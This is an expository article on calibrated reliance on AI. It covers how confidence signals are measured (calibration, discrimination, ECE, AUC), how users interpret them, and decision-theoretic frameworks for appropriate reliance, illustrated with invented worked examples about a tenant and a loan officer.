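# Calibrated reliance on AI: how confidence signals and their interpretation work together

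## What a confidence signal is and what appropriate reliance means

Calibrated reliance on AI means following an AI system when it is likely to be right, and checking its output or using one's own judgement when it is not. The subject draws on machine learning research into how well a system's confidence tracks its errors, and on psychological research into how people use advice of uncertain quality. Calibrated reliance matters most when people cannot judge an answer just by reading it. Many AI systems accompany their output with a confidence signal, which is anything shown to users that indicates how likely the output is to be right, such as a percentage, a hedging word or a refusal to answer. The signal's usefulness depends on its accuracy and on how users interpret it.

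Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how many days she has to respond to an eviction notice. The reply is ten days, with a note that the chatbot is "fairly sure". She can act on the answer, call the court to check it, or ignore it. Here the chatbot is the system and the tenant is the user.

### From internal estimate to decision

Four steps lie between the system's uncertainty and what the tenant does: an internal estimate, a stated signal, her belief and her decision. An error can enter at any step.

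Nobody can read the internal estimate directly. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe two ways to infer it. Researchers can use the probabilities the model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer, or they can ask the model the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. The estimate is wrong if the model answers "ten days" on nearly every run and the true figure is five. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes". They argue that better wording of uncertainty cannot remove these mistakes, because the model's internal confidence is high, and that only more knowledge can.

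The stated signal is the form in which the user sees the model's confidence estimate, and it is wrong when it doesn't match that estimate. For example, a model whose answers vary from run to run may still print "ten days" without qualification. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this mismatch in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, such as "I think", they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences containing it, then measured how well that average predicted the internal confidence behind the same hedge in new answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction was off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, for new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 for other datasets. Different hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence, so a change of wording conveyed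 little. The test was lenient because it let each model use "perhaps" in its own way and required only that the model use it consistently.

Then the tenant has to turn "fairly sure" into a belief. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, drew on earlier psychological studies for the average probabilities that people attach to 115 such phrases. "Fairly confident" comes out at 0.76, "reasonably certain" at 0.80 and plain "sure" at 0.83, which would put "fairly sure" at around three in four. But these are averages, and individual readers differ a great deal. According to Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. They also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or, among equally common events, when its consequences are severe. *How Unlikely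 Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", overlap enough across studies to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence work, though the scale must be rough, since "possible" is one of the five.

Features of the answer that have nothing to do with its accuracy also affect the tenant's belief. Steyvers and Peters point to length and the absence of hedges, and suspect that both especially influence people without expertise in the topic. The error at this step is the difference between how likely the tenant thinks the answer is to be right and how often answers with that signal are right.

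What she decides to do is separate from what she believes. Suppose she correctly believes there is a three in four chance that "ten days" is right. If a call to the court always settles the question, calling is worthwhile whenever the trouble of the call is less than a quarter of the harm a wrong answer would do. That is plainly true for an eviction but may not be for a café's opening hours. A tenant with an accurate belief who skips the call because she is tired has made an error of decision, and a better signal would not have helped her. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that errors of belief and errors of decision should be kept separate because they have different remedies. Someone with a wrong belief about the system may need its accuracy figures, while someone who does not bother to use a correct belief may need stronger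 incentives or an interface that makes them pause to think.

The word interpretation covers both of the user's steps, from signal to belief and from belief to decision.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be accurate in two senses, and a system may have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers marked 70%, 70% are right. Discrimination is the degree to which the signal differs between right and wrong answers. Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and attach confidence to them in three different ways:

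| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | Yes | Not at all | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% on the six right answers, 99% on the four wrong ones | No | Perfectly | 0.396 | 1.00 |
| 80% on five answers, four of them right; 40% on the other five, two of them right | Yes | Partly | 0 | 0.71 |

Yona and colleagues use the constant 60% to show that a calibrated score can be of little use. The number is accurate for the ten answers as a group but doesn't help the tenant judge the one she asked for. The example with 100% and 99% comes from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Comparing the two scores lets a user separate the right answers from the wrong ones without a mistake, but a user who takes 99% at face value will act on four wrong answers. Servajean and Servajean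 say that poor calibration makes the user misread the score, while a score with zero discrimination can't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the signal does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means it separates them completely. The 0.71 in the bottom row is a reasonable score for a language model, since Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

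In a simulation from the same paper, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 answers 25% of questions incorrectly. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. So a model can have an excellent calibration chart even when its confidence scores don't separate right from wrong answers well enough to decide which answers to use.

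The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in every bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

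The answers marked 100% and 99% all fall into one bin. Their average confidence is 0.996 and their accuracy is 0.6, so the error is the difference, 0.396. One weakness of this measure is that it gives a perfect score to the constant 60% in the table, which doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another is that the result can change with the choice of bins, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates.

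### Reliance, too much and too little

The terms for how people rely on AI come from earlier research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance, from disuse, meaning neglect or underuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

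Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, connected misuse and disuse to trust. In their account, trust is an attitude that guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and have no time to engage it. Trust beyond what the machine can do leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See already used the word "calibration", but they meant the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. They paired it with "resolution", which is how finely trust varies with differences in capability, and is roughly discrimination measured in the user.

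Later researchers shifted from studying trust to studying behaviour, partly because how much people said they trusted a system was a poor guide to whether they relied on it at the right moments. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, most from 2023 to 2025, and found that researchers still defined and measured appropriate reliance in different ways.

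*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) starts from a common definition, that reliance is appropriate when users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Accepting an incorrect output is then over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. This definition suits experimenters, who know the right answers and can count each kind of error. It is a poor standard for users, because they don't know whether a given output is correct and wouldn't need the advice if they did.

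Suppose that, on the ten questions where the system's answers are marked 60%, the tenant would get four right on her own and cannot tell the system's good answers from its bad ones. Her best policy is to follow the system every time, for an expected score of six out of ten. Using her own answer to any of the questions would lower that expected score. Yet the common definition counts following the four wrong answers as four cases of over-reliance.

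*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises the same objection with two identical loan applications. The system recommends both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the definition, following the advice was appropriate only in the first case, though no lender could have told the applications apart. The paper also describes a person who is right 60% of the time using a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the system in the rare case where it is wrong, it would be odd to call her reliance inappropriate.

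Guo and colleagues found that the definition of appropriate reliance can reverse the conclusion drawn from an experiment. In many studies, people working with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the system alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But when researchers count accepted errors and rejected correct answers, they find that most of the loss comes from accepted errors and conclude that people followed the system too much. The count also treats every error alike, so following the system when it was slightly less likely than the user to be right weighs as much as following it when it was far less likely.

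Fok and Weld instead judge the user's strategy, not the outcome. Reliance is appropriate if the user follows the system when she can expect it to do better than she would, and uses her own judgment otherwise. She over-relies if she follows the system more often than would give the best expected result with the information available, and under-relies if she follows it less often. Guo and colleagues turn this into a formal benchmark, the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker with the same information as the user.

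Appropriate reliance depends on the "information available" to the user. If she knows only her own track record and the system's, she can do no better than always going with the more accurate of the two. To do better than both, she needs something that varies from case to case, such as her own knowledge of the question or an explanation she can check. Often it is the confidence signal, and then appropriate reliance depends on how well the signal discriminates between right and wrong answers. The bottom row of the table shows the gain. If the tenant is right four times in ten whatever the system shows, she does no worse by following it even at 40%, so the signal doesn't help her. If she is right half the time, she should follow the answers marked 80% and use her own judgement on those marked 40%, which gives an expected six and a half right answers out of ten instead of six.

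That gain requires her to read the signal correctly. In the system with the 100% and 99% marks, a user who takes both numbers for near-certainty follows all ten answers and gets six right, just as she would if every answer were marked 60%. Another user, who has learned from experience to treat 99% as a warning, avoids all four errors. Such a learned correction is called recoding. Now suppose an engineer repairs the calibration, so that answers marked 99% are right 99 times in 100. The first user's reading of 99% becomes accurate without any effort from her, while the second user rejects good answers until she notices the change.

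## Theory: when improving one side helps, does nothing or does harm

Repairing a system's calibration can help one user and hurt another, as it did with the answers marked 99%. A small example with invented numbers shows when to expect each result. The scores are calculated from those numbers, not measured in a study.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gets 90% of the 60 easy ones right and 40% of the 40 hard ones, for a total of 54 + 16 = 70. The user gets 65% of both kinds right on her own, and she cannot tell by looking which questions are hard for the system. She can expect to score 65 if she ignores the system and 70 if she always follows it. If she followed it on the easy questions and answered the hard ones herself, she could expect to score 54 + 26 = 80. A good confidence signal can therefore add up to ten points over always following the system, provided she uses it well.

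### When both improvements are necessary

Suppose the system shows 70% confidence on every answer. This is calibrated but, like the constant 60% discussed earlier, doesn't help the user choose which answers to follow. An engineer can replace this signal with one that shows 90% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. Separately, a trainer can teach the user, who now follows every answer whatever the number, to follow only when the system's chance of being right exceeds her own, which is 65%.

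| | User always follows | User follows only above 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Flat signal, 70% on everything | 70 | 70 |
| 90% on easy questions, 40% on hard ones | 70 | 80 |

Either improvement alone leaves the score at 70. With the flat signal, the trained user compares 70% with 65% every time and always follows. With the better signal, the untrained user pays no attention to it. The two improvements are complements, meaning that each is worth more in the presence of the other. To check for this, let $S_{ij}$ be the score with signal $i$ and user $j$, where 0 stands for the old version and 1 for the improved one. Then compare what the better signal is worth to a trained user with what it is worth to an untrained one:

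$$I = (S_{11} - S_{01}) - (S_{10} - S_{00})$$

A positive $I$ means that the two improvements are complements. Here, $I$ = (80 − 70) − (70 − 70) = 10. An experimenter would find no effect from giving untrained users the better signal or from training users on the flat signal, but neither result would show that the improvement was worthless.

The economic definition is stricter. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two sources of information complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem. The pair in the table meets a similar condition, since $I$ cannot be negative whatever the user's own accuracy. When the signal improves, a user who ignores it gains nothing, and a user who reads it correctly never loses.

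It can be zero, though. If the user's own answers are right with probability $u$, then for $u$ between 0.4 and 0.9 the gain from using the good signal well, compared with the better of always following and never following, is

$$54 + 40u - \max(70,\ 100u)$$

The gain is largest, at 12 points, when $u$ is 0.7 and user and system are equally accurate overall. Outside that range, a fixed policy does as well as using the signal, as it did for the tenant who was right four times in ten.

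### When either repair is enough

Now suppose the system is overconfident and shows 99% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones. This is monotone miscalibration, because the numbers are too high but a higher number still means a higher chance of being right. A user who takes the numbers literally sees that both exceed 65%, follows every answer and scores 70. Another user, who has learned from experience that answers marked 80% are usually wrong, follows only those marked 99% and scores 80.

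| | User takes numbers literally | User knows what each number is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on easy questions, 80% on hard ones | 70 | 80 |
| 90% on easy questions, 40% on hard ones | 80 | 80 |

Either recalibrating the system or teaching the literal user to recode gives her the full ten points. After one repair the other adds nothing, so $I$ is (80 − 80) − (80 − 70) = −10 and the improvements are substitutes. The choice between them then depends on how much work each takes. One recalibration serves every user, but each user has to learn to recode separately, and she can learn only if she finds out which answers were right.

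A repair can also leave every decision unchanged. Lowering the mark on hard questions from 80% to 70% would cut the expected calibration error from 0.214 to 0.174, but the literal user would still follow every answer. At 60% she would stop following the answers to hard questions and get the full gain, even though 60% still overstates their true rate by 20 points. For a user who only has to choose between two answers, a miscalibrated number leads to a worse decision when it and the true rate fall on opposite sides of her threshold.

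### When a repair does harm

The second column of that table assumes that the user knows how often answers are correct at each confidence level in both versions. But a person who has learned to recode may remember only a rule of thumb, such as "follow at 95% or above". This rule works perfectly while the system shows 99% for easy answers and 80% for hard ones. If the engineer then recalibrates the system so that it shows 90% for easy answers, she rejects everything. Her score falls from 80 to 65, below the 70 she would get by following every answer.

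The loss lasts until she relearns the rule, and even then she only gets back to the 80 she had before. If relearning takes 200 questions, the repair costs her up to 30 right answers and never repays them. A literal user of the same system gains ten points per hundred at once. With a fraction $p$ of users holding the 95% rule and the rest reading literally, the average score at first changes by

$$10(1-p) - 15p = 10 - 25p$$

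which is negative once more than 40% of users have adapted to the old numbers. Recalibration is therefore safest early, before many people have learned to correct for the error, or together with a clear notice that the numbers have changed.

### What a user can undo and what she cannot

Recalibrating from 99% and 80% to 90% and 40% changes only the labels, because each old number corresponds to exactly one new number. A user who knows this mapping can make the correction herself. Replacing the flat 70% with 90% and 40% adds information that she could not have recovered from the 70% alone.

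The statistician David Blackwell developed the general theory behind this distinction. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source of information is more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with the first anything she could achieve with the second, whatever decision she faces. He connected this with a condition that is easier to check, whether someone who has the first source can imitate the second by blurring what she sees. Modern texts call the blurred version a garbling. He proved that a source is always at least as informative as its garblings, and that the converse holds when there are only two possible states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the equivalence beyond experiments with a finite number of outcomes. An answer that is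 either right or wrong is a two-state case, where the comparison depends on two kinds of error, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones.

The QuantEcon online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a numerical example. One test has three readings, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state of the world and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Replacing each middle reading with one of the outer two by coin toss produces a cruder test, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in one state and 0.25 and 0.75 in the other. A computer search finds this conversion but finds none that turns the cruder test back into the finer one.

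The same reasoning applies to the 100 questions. A user who sees 90% and 40% can reproduce the flat signal by ignoring the difference, but a user who sees 70% for every question can't tell which ones belong in which group. The 99% and 80% signal can be converted into the 90% and 40% signal and back. According to QuantEcon, a rational user makes the same decisions with any two signals that produce the same distribution of beliefs. Coloured dots or a reversed scale would therefore work as well as percentages for a user who knew the code. Monotone miscalibration is the easier case because the user only has to move her cut-off.

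Overconfidence often comes with some merging of confidence levels, which the user cannot undo. Suppose the system shows 99% on all the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones, and 80% on the other 20 hard ones. Then 62 of the 80 answers marked 99% are right. The best a user can do is follow those 80 answers and answer the other 20 questions herself, which scores 62 + 13 = 75, so no training can raise her score to 80. Liu and Cohan found hedging phrases that stand for nearly the same internal confidence, and these cause the same kind of loss.

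Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank every pair of signals. For example, it doesn't rank the 90% and 40% signal against another calibrated one that shows 100% on 20 answers and 62.5% on the remaining 80. The system is right 70 times in both cases. Our user, who is right 65% of the time, scores 80 with the first signal and 20 + 52 = 72 with the second. An expert who is right 95% of the time would never follow a 90% answer, so she stays at 95 with the first signal, while the second raises her score to 20 + 76 = 96. A developer choosing between the two signals would therefore have to know how accurate the users are on their own.

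### Users who do worse with more information

The theorem guarantees that better information never hurts a user who updates her beliefs correctly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, examines what happens to users who update incorrectly. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right. If she acts on it, she gains 20 if it is right and loses 30 if it is wrong, so she should act only if the chance exceeds 60%. Without further information she does nothing and gets 0. Now suppose she receives a signal that identifies some wrong answers with certainty and raises the chance for the rest to 56%. A user who reads the signal correctly still does nothing, because 56% is below the threshold. A user who overreacts and reads 56% as 63% acts and loses money on average, so she would have been better off without the signal.

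Underreaction is less harmful. Whitmeyer draws on earlier results showing that a user who moves only part of the way from her starting belief can never do worse with a signal than with none. But she may do worse with a finer signal than with a coarser one. Suppose a user moves exactly halfway, and a signal puts the chance at 0, 62.5% or 87.5%, each a third of the time. She reads 62.5% as 56%, so she passes up opportunities worth taking and earns 4.6 on average. If the signal merged the upper two levels into a single 75%, she would read it as 62.5%, act in both cases and earn 5. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort correct beliefs in a fixed way, only correct updating ensures that more information never hurts and sometimes helps. Adding levels to a confidence display can therefore make a user's decisions worse, even when every level is accurate.

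Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the balance as an identity. It holds for squared error and related measures of loss:

$$\text{gain from the AI} = v(A \mid H) - \text{penalty for misuse}$$

The term $v(A \mid H)$ is the most that the AI's information $A$ could add to what the person already knows, $H$. The penalty is the expected distance between her decisions and the best possible ones. The AI does harm when the penalty is larger than $v(A \mid H)$. A more valuable signal can also be one that people misuse more, so the two terms are not independent.

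How much an AI adds to a person's judgment can differ greatly from how well it performs alone. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, too low to justify treatment. If the two draw on separate evidence, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI relies on the same features of the same X-ray as the doctor, its flag adds almost nothing.

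The harm comes when the doctor mistakes the second situation for the first. Amin and colleagues model a person who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are but treats their evidence as independent, so she counts the shared part twice. If she already has less than half of the AI's evidence, the AI always helps her. With more overlap, a weak AI makes her judgments worse. When the overlap is 67% and her own evidence is as precise as what she knew beforehand, their formulas imply that an AI with less than 68% of her precision harms her. Between 68% and about 110%, the pair does better than either alone, and above that, the AI alone does better than the pair. When the overlap exceeds 75%, the pair is not best at any level of AI quality. She already knows how accurate she and the AI are, so better calibration cannot fix this error. She would need to know where the AI's evidence came from.

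### Measuring the two sides separately

To find out which side is at fault in a real experiment, Guo and colleagues compare people's scores with those of an ideal decision-maker who has to choose between the person's own answer and the system's. Their framework has these parts:

- The rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the better of always following the system and never following it. In the example it is 70.
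- The rational benchmark, $R$, is the ideal decision-maker's score when she uses the available information case by case. With the 90% and 40% signal it is 80.
- The value of complementation, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, is the most that combining person and system can add, here 10.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$, is the ideal score for someone who has to follow the system as often as the real person does but can choose the best cases for doing so.

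If the person's actual score is $B$, her reliance loss is $(R - R^m)/\Delta$, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Her discrimination loss is $(R^m - B)/\Delta$, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. This is the user's discrimination, not the signal's, which AUC measures. Guo and colleagues calculate how often a person follows the system using only the cases where the two disagree, so the figures below assume that disagreements are equally common on easy and hard questions.

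| What the user does with the 90% and 40% signal | Score | Best score at that rate of following | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the 60 easy answers | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows all 100 | 70 | 70 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follows none | 65 | 65 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Follows 60 at random | 68 | 80 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Follows 80 at random | 69 | 75 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A total loss of 1 means the person has lost the whole possible gain, and with a loss above 1 she does worse than the baseline. The user who follows 60 answers at random relies on the system exactly as often as she should, yet she does worse than someone who follows every answer. Telling her to trust the system more or less would not address her problem, which is that she picks the answers to follow at random.

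Rearranging the definitions gives

$$B = R_\varnothing + \Delta \times (1 - \text{reliance loss} - \text{discrimination loss})$$

The signal determines $\Delta$, and the bracket is the share of $\Delta$ that the user's interpretation secures. They are complements because they multiply, so improving one has no value when the other is zero. Recalibration changes only the bracket, leaving $\Delta$ at 10 because relabelling adds no information. The share rises from 0 to 1 for the literal user but falls from 1 to −0.5 for the user with the 95% rule. Better calibration can therefore make up for a user's poor interpretation, but better discrimination helps only if the user can interpret the signal.

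In the original framework, Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker sees everything about the case, including the full text of the question. She would learn nothing new from a confidence score computed from that text and the system's answer, so $R$ would stay the same. Signal quality sets the benchmark only when the benchmark is limited to what a real user can take in, as the 80 here is.

### What the framework found in earlier experiments

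Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with several kinds of AI help. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline. In terms of the example, $u$ was far from the system's accuracy and $\Delta$ was close to zero, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together. Following every suggestion was close to the best policy available in this task, although Raees and Papangelis hold that users who do this with a more accurate system are merely complying, and that this is not appropriate reliance.

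The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The pairs beat the baseline under every type of explanation, but they captured only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, meaning that they followed the AI on the wrong questions. This suggests that people need a signal or explanation that helps them tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and that a general warning about over-reliance would do little.

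In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the case, while others made a prediction before seeing the recommendation and then revised it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. On the new measures, predicting first reduced reliance loss, meaning that people came closer to the right amount of reliance. It also slightly increased discrimination loss, meaning that they got no better at choosing the cases in which to rely on the AI.

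The size of these discrimination losses depends on how one estimates the benchmark. When every case is unique, as hotel reviews are, no one can observe how often the AI is right on cases just like it. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the outcomes in the data as if the ideal decision-maker could foresee them, so she picks the right answer whenever either party has it. Suppose the 100 questions have two possible answers each, and user and system disagree on 40 of them. At least one of the two is then right on 87.5 questions, more than the 80 that the signal supports, so even someone who read the signal perfectly would appear to have a discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases and reached the same conclusions, so the direction of the findings is more certain than the size of the losses.

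A follow-up, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), measures wasted information by how well an ideal observer could do if she saw only a person's final decisions. This measure doesn't penalise mere relabelling, because the ideal observer can correct any consistent misreading. Guo, Wu and colleagues applied it to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total information value available, people's unaided judgements about 15%, and the judgements people made with the AI's help only about 30%. The participants had therefore lost information in front of them, rather than simply misreading the AI's scale.

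The same paper reports an experiment that resembles the complements table. The researchers asked 421 people to estimate house prices alone and then with one of two equally accurate AI models. One model had more to add because it used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could make little of them. This model reduced people's error by 5.96 percentage points without any explanation, and by 6.94 points with highlighting that showed where it had information people lacked. For the other model, which had less to add, the reduction with highlighting was 5.31 points, lower than that model's average across all displays. The aid to interpretation thus helped more where the AI had something new to contribute. Because the researchers deliberately created this difference between the models, the experiment shows that the pattern can occur but not how common it is.

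### Whether anyone knows the user's own judgement

Calculating the baseline, the benchmark and both losses requires knowing what the user would have answered alone. Most researchers find this out by asking her twice, before and after she sees the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2024 experiment with GPT-4o, participants answered each question themselves before they saw the advice, and could earn a bonus at both stages. The paper warns that showing the advice with the question gives people less reason to engage, which can inflate measured over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that the traditional definition counts a participant as over-reliant if she starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and ends with a wrong answer, even though she might have given the same answer without any advice.

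Asking people for their own prediction first has the drawback of changing their behaviour. If predicting first reduces reliance loss, as it did in the re-arrest experiment, then a two-stage study measures the reliance of people who have already thought about the question. The tenant with the eviction notice hasn't, and she may have no opinion about the number of days until the chatbot gives her one. In that case, nothing corresponds to the 65%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the usual set-up, in which a person receives advice and decides what to do with it, doesn't separate relying on an AI from agreeing with it. Only one of the common measures extends beyond a choice among fixed labels. It records how far a person shifts a numerical estimate towards the AI's, and there is no such measure for a paragraph of legal advice.

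The framework also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the system's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that someone estimating a quantity may settle on a figure in between. A user may also check the answer with a third party, as the tenant could by calling the court, depending on the effort involved. The ideal decision-maker knows how often the person and the system are each right, which a real user has to learn.

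Discrimination loss can come from misjudging the system or from misjudging oneself, and the framework doesn't separate the two. Self-knowledge matters less when the signal is good. Suppose the user believes she is right 75% of the time but is actually right 65% of the time. With the flat 70% signal, she rejects every answer and scores 65%, when accepting them all would have scored 70%. With the 90% and 40% signal, she still accepts the easy answers and rejects the hard ones, and scores 80%. She would make the same decisions if she believed her accuracy was anywhere between 40% and 90%, so a rough idea of her own ability is enough.

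## Theory and tests: calibrated confidence for users with knowledge of their own

In the examples so far, the user was right equally often on every question, so she had only the system's number to help her decide which cases to treat differently. Most professionals also have their own information about each case. A doctor has examined the patient, and a loan officer has met the applicant, so each leans one way before seeing the system's output. A perfectly calibrated number can mislead such a user even if she uses it sensibly.

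### A calibrated number that points the wrong way

Suppose a bank's system reads an applicant's file and estimates the chance that he will repay a loan. A loan officer reads the same file and also interviews him. Of 400 applicants, half have strong files and half have weak ones, and half of each group interview well. The officer gives file and interview equal weight, so her confidence is high when both are good, low when both are poor and middling when they conflict. In fact the interview is the better guide. With invented numbers, repayment looks like this:

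| Officer's own confidence | System shows 40% (weak file) | System shows 60% (strong file) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 100 repay | no applicants | 10% |
| Middling | 70 of 100 repay | 30 of 100 repay | 50% |
| High | no applicants | 90 of 100 repay | 90% |
| All levels | 80 of 200, or 40% | 120 of 200, or 60% | 50% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, and nobody could predict repayment better from the file alone. The applicants the officer is more confident about also repay more often. Yet among applicants she feels lukewarm about, those the system marks 40% repay more than twice as often as those it marks 60%. This is because an applicant with a strong file who leaves her only lukewarm must have interviewed badly.

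A decision is right if the officer approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. The best policy is to approve the high group, refuse the low group and, in the middling group, approve only the applicants marked 40%. That gets 320 of 400 decisions right, or 80%. An officer who assumes that a higher number makes repayment more likely will never do this. If she ignores the system and treats all middling applicants alike, she gets 70% right. If she uses the system to settle her doubtful cases, which is the most natural use for it, she approves the middling applicants marked 60%, refuses those marked 40% and gets only 60% right.

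The two numbers give the officer all the information she needs, and she could use it if she knew the table. But she would have to read the scale backwards for one group of applicants and not for the others, which is harder than correcting for an overconfident system, where she would only have to move a cut-off.

### Why calibration alone cannot guarantee good decisions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, worked out the general case. They wanted to explain why people often make poor use of calibrated confidence and, in one experiment, decided better with deliberately distorted numbers. In their model, a user has some confidence $h$ that an event will happen, then sees the system's confidence $b$ and decides yes (1) or no (0). Her decision rule $\pi$ is monotone if more confidence on either side never turns a yes into a no:

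$$\pi(h,b) \le \pi(h',b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

They argue that a rational user will follow a monotone rule. They then prove an impossibility theorem, which states that in infinitely many situations every monotone rule does worse than the best rule, even though the system is perfectly calibrated and the event is more frequent when the user is more confident. This can happen even when the system's number is the true probability given everything it can observe, as in the loan example.

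The theorem proves that such situations exist, not that they are common. Its use of "rational" is also debatable, because an officer who had worked out why middling applicants with strong files default would be right to break the rule. The assumption is more convincing as a description of how people behave when nobody has explained this to them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found support for it in existing data on 471 people, who made 15,063 predictions about the period of paintings, sarcasm in online comments, the city in a photograph and people's incomes. Whatever their initial confidence, participants moved further towards a yes when the AI's number was higher.

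### Human-alignment

The property missing from the loan table is human-alignment. A system's confidence is perfectly aligned with a user's if the chance of the event, $Y=1$, never falls as both rise:

$$P(Y=1 \mid h,b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h',b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

The middling row violates this by 0.4, the gap between 70% and 30%. Alignment depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the system showed 80% and 95% instead of 40% and 60%, its calibration would be much worse but its alignment would not change.

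When alignment is perfect, some monotone rule is the best possible rule. When it is imperfect, the loss has a limit. Let $\alpha$ be the largest violation (the formal definition also allows a small share of cases to be set aside), and let $u(t,y)$ be the payoff from decision $t$ when the outcome is $y$. Then some monotone rule comes within this distance of the best expected payoff:

$$\alpha\left[u(1,1)-u(0,1)+\tfrac{3}{2}\bigl(u(0,0)-u(1,0)\bigr)\right]$$

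If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bracket equals 2.5, so violations of up to 0.02 reduce the number of right decisions by at most five in a hundred. In the loan table, $\alpha$ is 0.4, so the formula gives a maximum loss of all hundred, while the actual loss is ten. The guarantee is therefore informative only when alignment is nearly perfect. It also shows only that a good monotone rule exists, and the user still has to find it.

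### Calibrating within each level of the user's confidence

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which calibrates the system separately within each of several groups. Computer scientists introduced it in 2018 to make predictions fair across groups of people. Here the groups are defined by the user's own confidence. The bank's system would first ask the officer for her impression of the applicant. If it was middling, the system would show 70% instead of 40% for a weak file, and 30% instead of 60% for a strong one. It would show 10% for the low group and 90% for the high group. An officer who approves everyone above 50% would then get the full 80% of decisions right.

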